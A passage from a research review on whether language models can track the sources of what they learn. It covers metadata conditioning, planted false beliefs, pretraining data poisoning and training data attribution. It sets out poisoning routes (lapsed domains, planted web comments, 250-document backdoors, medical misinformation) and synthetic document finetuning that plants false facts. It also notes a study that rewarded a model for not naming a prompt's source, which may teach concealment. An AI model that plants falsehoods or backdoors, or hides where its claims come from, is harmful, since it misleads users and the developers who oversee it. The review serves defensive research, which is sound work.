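A forum whose false claims are consistent with each other could therefore be harder for a model to discount than one whose members make careless mistakes. A source label would help only if other training data showed that the forum was wrong. Even explicitly labeling a document as false may not be enough, since *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that such labels weakened planted beliefs only when the claims were egregious.

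Tracking reliability within a document can improve a model's predictions. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a toy setting where neighbouring statements tend to be true or false together, as they would if some speakers were careful and others careless. A model can predict the second statement better if it has inferred from the first whether the speaker is careful. A source label could supply that information from the start.

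### Web addresses in pretraining

Adding such labels to real training data is called metadata conditioning. In Gao and colleagues' method, each document in the first 90% of pretraining begins with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. The last 10% has no labels, so that the model also works without them. The model is never trained to predict the labels, so it gets no practice at naming a source.

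Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 across ten tasks, compared with 55.7 for a standard model trained on the same 160 billion tokens. The standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so training with labels took a third less data. The last stage of training, which omits the labels, was essential. On a set of difficult science questions, a model trained with labels throughout scored 28.8 when tested without them, while the standard model scored 42.7. The researchers ran each experiment only once, but found improvements at four model sizes and on three collections of web text.

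The labels still influenced the model after the unlabelled stage. With no worked examples in the prompt, it scored 54.7 on a set of common-sense questions. Putting the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, in front of each question raised the score to 60.9, while the address of the anonymous message board 4chan lowered it to 53.6. But the model may just have been imitating the sort of text each site contains, which isn't quite the same as learning which site to believe. Gao and colleagues conclude from tests with scrambled addresses that the labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

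### When the prompt doesn't reveal the source

Labels can also make a model worse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* tested labels on artificial strings of symbols. Each string followed one of 32 grammars, defined by five binary choices. Half of the training strings came with a label that revealed some or all of these choices. The researchers then gave the models the start of an unlabeled string and checked whether they completed it grammatically.

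| Choices revealed by the labels | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

With very short prompts, models trained on detailed labels failed almost completely. With longer ones, some of them did slightly better than the model trained without labels. Completing a string involves guessing the rules from the prompt and then following them. If x is the prompt, y the completion and j the label, the probability of a completion is:

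P(y | x) = sum over j of P(y | x, j) × P(j | x)

Labels make the first factor easier to learn because they identify which rules apply during training. But the model gets less practice at the second factor, working out the label from the text, which it must do when the label is missing. Probe results supported this explanation. After five symbols, probes could barely identify the rules in models trained with detailed labels, but most of the gap had closed by 50 to 100 symbols.

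A user's question is often short and doesn't indicate which source would answer it best. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found that the amount of context in the prompt matters with real text too. They put full web addresses in front of 90% of documents throughout pretraining. With five worked examples in the prompt, their model needed 60 billion training tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion, and it finished with an average score of 47.8 against 46.7. With no examples, the scores were nearly the same, at 46.9 and 46.7.

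They couldn't reproduce Gao and colleagues' improvement. Their version of that method scored 46.7 with five examples, the same as standard training. They suggest that different data, models or scoring software may be responsible. Labelling therefore seems to help a little, but the benefit seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

### Which labels help and where to put them

If web addresses helped mainly by showing a model which sources to trust, quality labels should help too. Fan and colleagues labelled pages with scores from 0 to 5 for educational value and found no benefit. Adding the scores to web addresses cancelled out the addresses' benefit. But a few broad grades may have been too crude, and educational value is a poor measure of accuracy, since a clearly written textbook chapter can be out of date.

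A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), used quality scores at least ten times as fine, which sped up training about as much as addresses did. Detailed topic labels helped somewhat less, and broad ones still didn't help. Combining addresses with fine quality scores gave no lasting gain over using either alone. *Beyond URLs* also notes that the end of an address often briefly summarizes the page, which makes the text easier to predict. Some of the benefit of an address therefore comes from revealing the subject rather than from identifying a reliable publisher.

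They also tried putting labels after the text and training the model to predict them. This is closer to teaching source memory, because the model has to work out the label from what it has read. Detailed topic labels raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.3, but addresses only raised it to 46.8. The label's position also seems to affect whether a model learns which sources to trust. When Li and colleagues put newspaper names at the end of the biographies, the model's internal representations no longer separated the newspapers that other text had backed from those it hadn't.

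The pretraining studies all measured speed, scores on general tasks or the ability to steer a model's output. None tested whether a model gave a claim more weight because it came from a better source. Gao and colleagues' ten tasks included TruthfulQA, the test built from common misconceptions, and labels raised the score on it from 35.2 to 38.5. But a standard model trained on 50% more data scored 37.8, so the gain may mostly reflect the same general improvement as on other tasks.

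The grammar experiments measured calibration only for predictions of the next symbol. Training with labels made no significant difference when the models were tested without them. This result provides little evidence about factual confidence, because the strings contained no facts. A more direct test would pretrain a model on labelled text from sources like the handbook and the forum, then ask about facts that only one of them mentioned. If labels work, the model should be less confident about facts from the worse source, even when it sees no label.

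### Labels that take over

A model can also learn to trust a label too much. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The correct option always had "(Reward: 5)" beside it, and the others had "(Reward: 0)". Training rewarded the models equally whether they learned to answer the question, follow the label, or do both.

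When Jia and Wu moved the high reward to a wrong option, the models trained with labels chose that option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models trained on the same questions without labels. With no label present, the models trained with labels still answered 72–78% of questions correctly, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. The nonsense word "Florp" had the same effect as "Reward", so the word itself was not the cause. Telling two of the models to ignore the label made almost no difference.

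Krasheninnikov and colleagues had seen a milder version of this. When their tags were 95% reliable, the model absorbed more from false definitions with the good tag than from true definitions with the bad tag, even though it had also trained on questions and answers that showed which definitions were true.

This behaviour isn't always unreasonable. Suppose a model's own answers are right with probability s and the label is right with probability r, that their errors are independent, and that every wrong option is equally likely. If they disagree, the odds in favour of the label's option over the model's are:

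r(1 − s) / (s(1 − r))

A model that is right 78% of the time should follow a label that is right 90% of the time, because when the two disagree, the odds favor the label by about 2.5 to 1. It should not follow a label that is right 60% of the time. Jia and Wu's labels were always right in training, so the models could not learn when to ignore them. A model trained on science questions followed misleading labels 5.3% of the time when its training labels were right only half the time, compared with 94.6% when they were always right.

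Training with perfect labels may also make a model less likely to learn the task itself. On maths problems, models tested without labels scored 81–87% after training with labels that were right half the time, but 32–41% after training with perfect ones. The losses were much smaller on other questions. Jia and Wu suggest that following the label may be easier to learn than solving the problems, though they didn't test this.

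Web addresses in ordinary pretraining are probably less dangerous than labels that mark the right answer, because a web address doesn't show which of several statements is true and no large website is always right. But the experiment shows that good performance without labels doesn't prove a model would use them sensibly. Developers who train with source labels should also attach the wrong address to a claim and measure how much the model's answer changes.

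A model can learn how far to trust a source, then keep that level of trust after the source's reliability changes. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) trained small networks on prediction problems that came with a description of the likely answer. The descriptions were right 90%, 99% or 100% of the time, depending on the network. Each network gave them nearly the ideal weight for its own training data, but kept using that weight when the researchers changed how reliable the descriptions were. With no other examples to go on, it could not detect the change. A language model could likewise keep trusting a website after it changed hands.

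## Planted falsehoods and whether source memory would stop them

Developers train language models mostly on web pages that strangers wrote, so a website's new owner can use it to plant falsehoods in a model. Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could buy lapsed web addresses that public datasets still pointed to, or edit Wikipedia articles. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) later studied a wider route, public comments on other people's pages.

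They estimated the chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page would put it into a training set:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl. When they put false comments into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion to plain text. About 5.5% of those pages then passed the format, language and quality filters used for Dolma 3, an open training collection. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.13%, which is larger than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3.

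The comparison exaggerates the threat somewhat, because an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13% of them. The researchers also didn't post on live sites, where moderators and spam protection would stop some comments. But an attacker may need far fewer documents. Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough to give a model, whatever its size, a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. At that 0.13% rate, getting 250 documents into the training set would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. A false claim about a well-known subject would probably need more, because true accounts in the data would contradict it, while nothing in the data contradicts a backdoor.

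### What small amounts of planted text do

Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and checked how often each model gave a higher probability to new sentences favouring the promoted company. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text amounting to 0.001% of training tokens raised that rate from 52.5% to 63.7%. After the further training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, the gap shrank to 2.3 percentage points. The smallest models kept more of the effect, so it may be weaker in commercial models, which are much larger.

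In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced the same proportion of tokens, 0.001%, in The Pile, a popular training collection, with medical misinformation. According to figures quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, or one million tokens out of 100 billion, led to 4.8% more harmful content. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

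Even asking a model directly about a planted falsehood can mislead a developer about the damage. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matched models on the true versions. In direct tests, the models trained on falsehoods favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. They then tested the models in a guessing game with a board of eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule picked the city that best fitted its answers.

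Training on planted falsehoods raised the share of games that ended on the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. But it lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city. Someone who saw only that third city as the final answer would have little reason to connect the error with the planted claim.

Tian and Rizoiu found a similar effect with real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Models trained on the posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 included the number 183, while others included figures such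 as 13 or 133. A source record tied to the exact wording of the posts could easily miss these altered versions.

### How firmly a planted belief can hold

Researchers sometimes plant false beliefs, for instance to build models for safety tests. A common method is synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues used it to plant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

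For each fact, the researchers started from a detailed description of a world where it was true. A language model turned this into 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, of about 500 tokens each. They trained Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried stating the falsehood in the prompt and editing the weights that seemed to store the fact.

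The researchers first tested generality, meaning whether the model used the falsehood in related tasks. For example, after planting the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents generally relied on the planted claims in such tasks, as did models given the claims in a prompt, but direct editing mostly failed. Models trained only on paraphrases of one account, instead of on varied documents, still repeated the claim when asked but used it less in other tasks.

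To test robustness, the researchers told each model, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly weakened beliefs planted by training, but it substantially weakened those planted by a prompt. Most trained models also held their position through a four-turn argument with Claude 4 Sonnet, which pointed out contradictions. Giving another model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made almost no difference.

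Finally, they examined internal representations with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements. The probe classified most planted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, they planted 20 true facts and 20 false ones and looked for any direction in the activations that separated false statements from true ones.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the stricter probe detect it? |
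|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

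Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, since the probe may have picked up quirks of the generated text. But belief in the egregious claims was clearly weaker in the other tests too. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Basic knowledge gives a model some protection, but mainly against claims that few readers would believe anyway. Larger models held planted beliefs at least as strongly as smaller ones, so size doesn't seem to help.

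### Filtering before training

Developers can use provenance to remove suspect text before training, which doesn't require the model to remember anything. Current filters mostly judge the quality of whole documents. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so the filters did little to pick out the planted text.

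Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from articles, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. They didn't test how much poison these measures would catch.

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* classifies the parts of The Pile by how well people check what goes into them. It lists PubMed's medical papers and a collection of court opinions as stable, and the open web, GitHub and YouTube subtitles as vulnerable. It counts Wikipedia as stable because its editors police it, although a well-timed false edit could still end up in a downloaded copy.

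A developer can't discard all vulnerable text, because Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3. Removing only the comments would discard much less text, but it would also remove useful discussions and corrections.

### Discounting during training

A model could instead learn less from a doubtful source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a model can learn to trust one tag over another. Gao and colleagues trained models on text with web addresses, then reduced harmful outputs by adding suitable source information to the prompts. Neither result shows that a model would resist a deliberate falsehood.

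Slocum and colleagues tested whether models without special training discount less credible documents. They revised the generated documents in four ways: naming well-known people and institutions, naming invented but believable ones, removing every sign of who was speaking, or replacing technical terms with everyday language. The first three versions planted the belief equally well. Everyday language weakened it on some tests, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the loss of authority may not have been the reason.

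None of those versions came from an openly unreliable source. In a harsher test, the researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. Even a longer notice that identified the false parts made little difference except for egregious claims. Yet models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy when shown them and asked. Ahdritz and Kleiman found the same gap between recognising unreliable documents and discounting them when models read labelled documents in a prompt.

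One intervention did work. The researchers trained a model on conversations whose instructions said the facts were false but told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instructions, the model didn't believe the facts. They suggest the training had affected how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents, instead of conversations, only partly prevented the false belief.

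Discounting documents one at a time may not be enough, even for a model that does it well. Suppose a learner starts with odds of a million to one against a claim, and treats each document as an independent report from a source that is right only 51% of the time. Each document multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04. After roughly 345 documents, the learner thinks the claim is as likely as not. Slocum and colleagues' models typically adopted the false beliefs after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. To resist, the learner would need to recognise that all the documents came from the same place and count them as one report.

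### Doubt when answering

Source memory could also help after a model has learned a falsehood, by giving it a reason to doubt a particular belief. The warning in Slocum and colleagues' experiment gave no such reason because it didn't identify which belief was false. A model told only that one of its many thousands of beliefs is wrong should barely lower its confidence in any of them. Their result is therefore weaker evidence against source memory than it seems. A fairer test would be to tell the model that everything it had learned about baking temperatures came from one suspicious batch of documents.

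The models could sometimes identify the subject of their recent training. When told that they had learned something false, some trained only on the generated documents mentioned the planted topic, such as Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. But they mentioned it about as often when told that they had learned something true, so the training had made the topic unusually prominent without marking it as false. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data made these mentions less frequent, and starting each generated document with a fixed tag that the model wasn't trained to predict almost eliminated them.

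The model's activations seem to contain some information about how it learned a claim. The stricter probe was trained partly on true facts that the researchers had also planted, so it had to ignore differences between planted and ordinary knowledge. When the researchers left those facts out, the probe caught more of the false claims about earlier events, though it still missed every claim about events after the training data ended. No experiment has shown a model using information about how it learned a claim to lower its confidence in it.

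Models are much better at identifying the source of a falsehood when it is in their prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, reported that when Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. They wanted a model that would believe such facts rather than just go along with them, so that researchers could test it in invented situations without retraining it each time.

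The researchers generated documents about thousands of false facts and put the relevant fact, inside a tag, before each document. They trained the model to predict only the documents. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked simple questions about it. The original model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. When users pushed back, though, these beliefs were weaker than those planted by training a separate model on each fact.

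The researchers also decoded the model's activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but after training they appeared only about as often as they did for true facts. Training therefore made the model less likely to name the source and less likely to register the claim as false. This fits the idea that knowing a claim's source helps the model doubt it, but the training could have weakened each separately.

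In a later stage, the researchers rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this could have taught it not to mention the source without changing what it believed. A developer who rewarded answers for sounding authoritative might accidentally cause a similar problem.

A developer can also check answers against an outside reference, which requires no source memory. Alber and colleagues compared medical statements with a database of known relationships between diseases, drugs and other concepts, and caught 91.9% of harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the precision as 81.3%, so nearly a fifth of the flagged material was harmless. This method needs a reliable database, which many subjects lack.

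### Finding and removing the cause

Once someone notices a planted belief, the developer has to find where it came from. Tools that locate the training documents behind an output may help. Developers can also compare a model's activations before and after a round of training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the difference reveals the subject of the training. Slocum and colleagues could detect the subject even while their models were processing unrelated web pages.

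This comparison needs a copy of the model from before the poisoning, and it works best when one subject dominates the new training data. If an attacker had inserted a few hundred comments into pretraining, there would be no clean earlier copy, and the comments would be a tiny part of what the model learned.

Removing the falsehood is harder than finding it. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training one group of poisoned models on other text, false capitals rose from 121 to 146 of 165 answers. Training on the true capitals fixed the direct answers, but not always the decisions that depended on them. In one version, where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models favoured the true capital at least 96.4% of the time but won only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from chance. Clean models that received the same extra training won 88.4%.

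The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, as they usually would on the web. Those models won 82.7% of games after correction. The size of the problem is uncertain because Tian and Rizoiu ran the correction tests with only three sets of capitals, and in some other model families the extra training harmed even the clean models.

The surest remedy is to retrain without the planted documents. A good provenance record would make this more practical, because a developer who found one planted document could look for others that arrived by the same route. Retraining a large model from scratch would still be very expensive.

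### Forged and borrowed sources

All of these defences are vulnerable to an attacker who imitates a trusted source or takes one over. Attackers currently gain little from imitation, because models hardly respond to how credible a document appears. They would gain more if developers taught models to trust certain sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model, for instance, readily absorbed false definitions that carried a usually reliable tag, so an attacker who obtained that tag could have exploited the trust the model had learned.

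Taking over a source is harder to guard against. A comment under a newspaper article shares the newspaper's web address, and anyone who buys a lapsed domain can publish under its old address. A source's good track record doesn't solve this, because the attacker chooses which subject to falsify. An encyclopedia could be right 99% of the time and still be wrong in the one article that someone altered just before a developer downloaded it.

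The best reply is that the collector can record where text came from instead of relying on what the text claims. It can note the page's address, the date, whether the words were in the article or the comments, whether strangers can post there, and whether the passage was there on the previous visit. Someone can sign a comment "World Health Organization", but can't easily change that record. A label such as "reader comment, first seen this month" would give a model much better grounds for doubt than the newspaper's name. None of the experiments described here trained a model with labels like this.

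Such a record would expose many borrowed sources, but it can't establish who wrote a text or whether it is true. It would miss an attacker who bought a website and ran it honestly for years before using it to plant falsehoods. It could even make a campaign look more credible, because one person's comments on thousands of websites would appear under thousands of different addresses. Graf and colleagues found that filtering out duplicate documents made no difference to how many planted comments survived. The collector would have to compare the comments' wording and timing across sites to recognise that they came from one person.

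## Tracing an answer to its training data from outside the model

Training data attribution keeps source memory outside the model. After the model answers, separate software searches the training data, or a compressed record of it, for the documents that contributed to the answer.

### Supporting an answer and causing it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes two aims of this kind of search. Corroborative attribution looks for documents that support a statement, and contributive attribution looks for documents that caused the model to make it. A page saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia supports that answer even if the model learned it elsewhere. A document can also cause an answer without stating it. For example, a model may guess that a man spoke Dutch because its training data said he was born in Amsterdam.

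A faithful citation has to point to documents that both support the model's answer and caused the model to give it. Supporting documents are enough for someone checking a fact, but a developer who wants to remove a falsehood has to find the documents that caused it.

### Matching the words

The simplest approach is to search the training data for text with the same wording as the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models, whose training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system has five steps.

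1. The software finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long or contain rare words. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

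Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds because the index is sorted like a dictionary. For example, a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The user could open a training document with the same words and usually find its web address, which helps them judge whether to believe it.

Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it. A shared phrase may appear on thousands of pages or mean something different in context. Rewording can also hide the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke up the matching text.

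### How influence functions work

Influence functions address the question of cause. They estimate how a model's answer would change if developers removed one document and trained the model again, without actually retraining it. If q is a question with its answer and z is a training document, the influence of z on q is:

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which for an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The first term, ∇L(q), is the gradient of the answer's loss, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The last term is the same list for the document. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the data constrains the weights tightly, and multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, reduces those weights' contribution.

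Suppose a toy model has two weights and was trained on 1,000 documents. The first weight handles the phrasing of sentences about capital cities, and the second links Australia to Canberra. The answer "Canberra" has the gradient (3, 1). Document A, about the capital of Peru, has the gradient (3, 0), while document B, which states that Canberra is Australia's capital, has (0, 2). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives A a score of 9 and B a score of 2, so A seems to matter more.

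But many documents contain sentences about capitals, so the first weight is hard to move. If the curvature is 9 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, the influence scores are:

A: (3 × 3) / 9 = 1

B: (1 × 2) / 0.5 = 4

B now ranks first. It is one of 1,000 documents, so removing it should raise the loss by about 4/1,000 and lower the probability of "Canberra" by about 0.4%. A document that names Sydney as the capital might have the gradient (0, −1) and a score of −2, so removing it would make "Canberra" slightly more likely.

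A model with 8 billion weights would have a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also lists several theoretical problems. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. Random differences between training runs can change the effect of removing a document. Removing one document at a time can also miss the combined effect of a group. If 1,000 pages say that Paris is the capital of France, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a score near zero even though together they taught the model the fact.

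### Comparing gradients at full scale

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, got a version of this to work for an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages in its training data. Their method, TrackStar, scales down the gradients of weights whose gradients are usually large, then uses a random projection to compress each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers. It uses a simplified Hessian to downplay what all questions of one type have in common, such as the words "is located in the following country". Finally, it scales the compressed gradients to the same length and compares each passage's gradient with the answer's by cosine similarity, the measure Krasheninnikov and colleagues used to compare definitions with questions.

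Methods that do well on small tests can fail at this scale. *TRAK* (2023), an earlier gradient method, used a benchmark in which a model learns new facts from Wikipedia abstracts and the method has to find the abstracts that state them. Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK scored 0.401 when each question came with 300 wrong candidates, but only 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences. A score of 1 would mean always ranking a supporting sentence first.

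They then tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, comparing it with BM25 and with Gecko, which searches by meaning. They checked whether the top ten results included a document that stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each result and recorded the average change in the probability of the right answer.

| Text searched | Method | Facts with a supporting document in the top ten | Change in the right answer's probability |
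|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Gecko | 79.4% | +0.31% |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% |
| All training passages | BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| All training passages | Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| All training passages | TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Ordinary search was much better at finding documents that stated a fact, but the documents TrackStar chose had more effect on the model. Even Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, less than the sentences TrackStar chose did.

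This test of influence favours TrackStar, though, because TrackStar selects documents whose gradients resemble the answer's, and a training step on such a document should raise the answer's probability almost by design. The test also measures a document's effect on the finished model, so it could miss a document that taught the model a fact early in training but would have little further effect.

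Many of TrackStar's results were only partly related to the fact. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top result was about Alemayehu Mariam, a professor in California. The model may have based its answer on the first name. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top ten results stated the fact. Influence and support matched more closely in larger models and after longer training, but still differed considerably in the largest model.

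### Removing the sentences and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested cause more directly by training small models with and without the relevant text. They chose 3,221 facts that each link two names, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, where both names appeared together at least ten times in Wikipedia. A model trained on all of Wikipedia knew about 660 of these facts (20.5%). For each fact it knew, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, and also sentences that mentioned only one if that name was fairly rare. They then trained a new model on the remaining text.

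The new model failed on only 261 of the facts that the first had answered correctly, so it still got about 60% of them right. The filter may have missed some nicknames and indirect references, and the model could have guessed some answers from related facts. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) also found that a model still got many facts right in Persian after researchers had removed the Persian sentences that mentioned both names, though it could have learned those facts from text in another language. A model may therefore be able to give the right answer without training on any sentence that states the fact.

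For the 261 lost facts, the researchers checked whether influence methods could find sentences that mentioned both names. At most 26% of the top ten results did, or 35% in a similar test on another text collection. With K-FAC, a more elaborate approximation of the Hessian, 66% of the top Wikipedia results mentioned only one of the two names, and 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", with some results in both groups. Scaling gradients to the same length, which greatly helped TrackStar, probably gives these short fragments too much weight.

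The methods worked better for some rules of grammar, where up to 86% of the top results contained the right construction. Facts may be harder because a model learns them partly from sentences that don't state them. If so, some results that look like mistakes could have influenced the model, but we can't tell which ones just by reading them.

### Invented articles with known sources

These methods are easier to score when the source of each fact is known. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) created 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and ideas that don't exist. They trained nine open models further on these articles and asked five short questions about each article. A tracing method then had to find the right article from the model's answer.

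They also wrote several versions of each article. Paraphrases kept the facts and counted as correct sources. "Anti-documents" kept the subject, style and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the questions, so a method that only matched topics would tend to rank them highly. The researchers also disguised the questions, for instance by surrounding them with irrelevant text.

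They compared eleven ordinary search methods with two of their own, SteerFuse and ScoringModel. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a measure of whether a document's internal representation in the model points towards the answer. ScoringModel is a small network trained to match answers with their sources, using text features and the model's activations. They tested this network on articles left out of its own training. The table shows how often a correct source appeared in the top ten results, averaged over the nine models.

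| Question | Best ordinary search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Some words replaced by code words | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

ScoringModel did best in every comparison, even against the strongest ordinary search for each model and type of question. But it rarely found the source when the question was indirect, and users often ask questions that don't resemble the text a model learned from.

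Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer but doesn't prove that the document caused it. The scoring also never counts an anti-document as a source, even if a model learned a changed fact from one. And because the methods rank documents and cannot reject them all, they would return ten candidates even for an answer the model had made up.

### Grouping documents into regions

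Scores for single documents can be too noisy to interpret, so Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, averaged them within each of 576 regions of OLMo 3's training data. Each region combines one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, such as science articles or customer support pages about literature. They averaged up to 10,000 documents per region, which makes the noise up to 100 times smaller if the errors in the scores are random and independent.

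The study used TrackStar-style scores to find the regions of the training data that most helped a 7-billion-parameter model on four tests, then had the model unlearn text from those regions or, for comparison, from random regions on the same topics. On a test of social reasoning, unlearning the high-scoring regions lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random ones. The difference was close to zero on two other tests, and on a science test, unlearning the random regions lowered accuracy slightly more.

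A region can't serve as a citation. To use regions for setting confidence, developers would need to group documents by reliability. Topic and format are only rough guides to reliability, since a careful medical article and a careless one would fall into the same region.

### Whether the amount of support predicts a right answer

If correct answers have more support in the training data than wrong ones, a trace could help a model judge how confident to be. The simplest trace counts how often a fact appears. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), for example, counts sentences that mention both names in a fact, including variants of a name such as "Boeing" and "Boeing Commercial Airplanes".

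In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions more accurately when more of their training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. In 2024, Kalai and Vempala derived a related minimum hallucination rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a newly pretrained model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

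These results concern averages over many facts. To improve a confidence estimate for a particular answer, a count must also provide information that the model's own probabilities don't. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this with two RedPajama models and most of their 1.3 trillion training tokens. They counted how often phrases from each question and answer appeared in the data, then tried to predict which answers were wrong.

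The counts alone were weak predictors. On general knowledge questions, counts of phrases from the question scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probability the model assigned to its answer was a better predictor. Very common answers were often wrong, perhaps because the model was defaulting to stock phrases.

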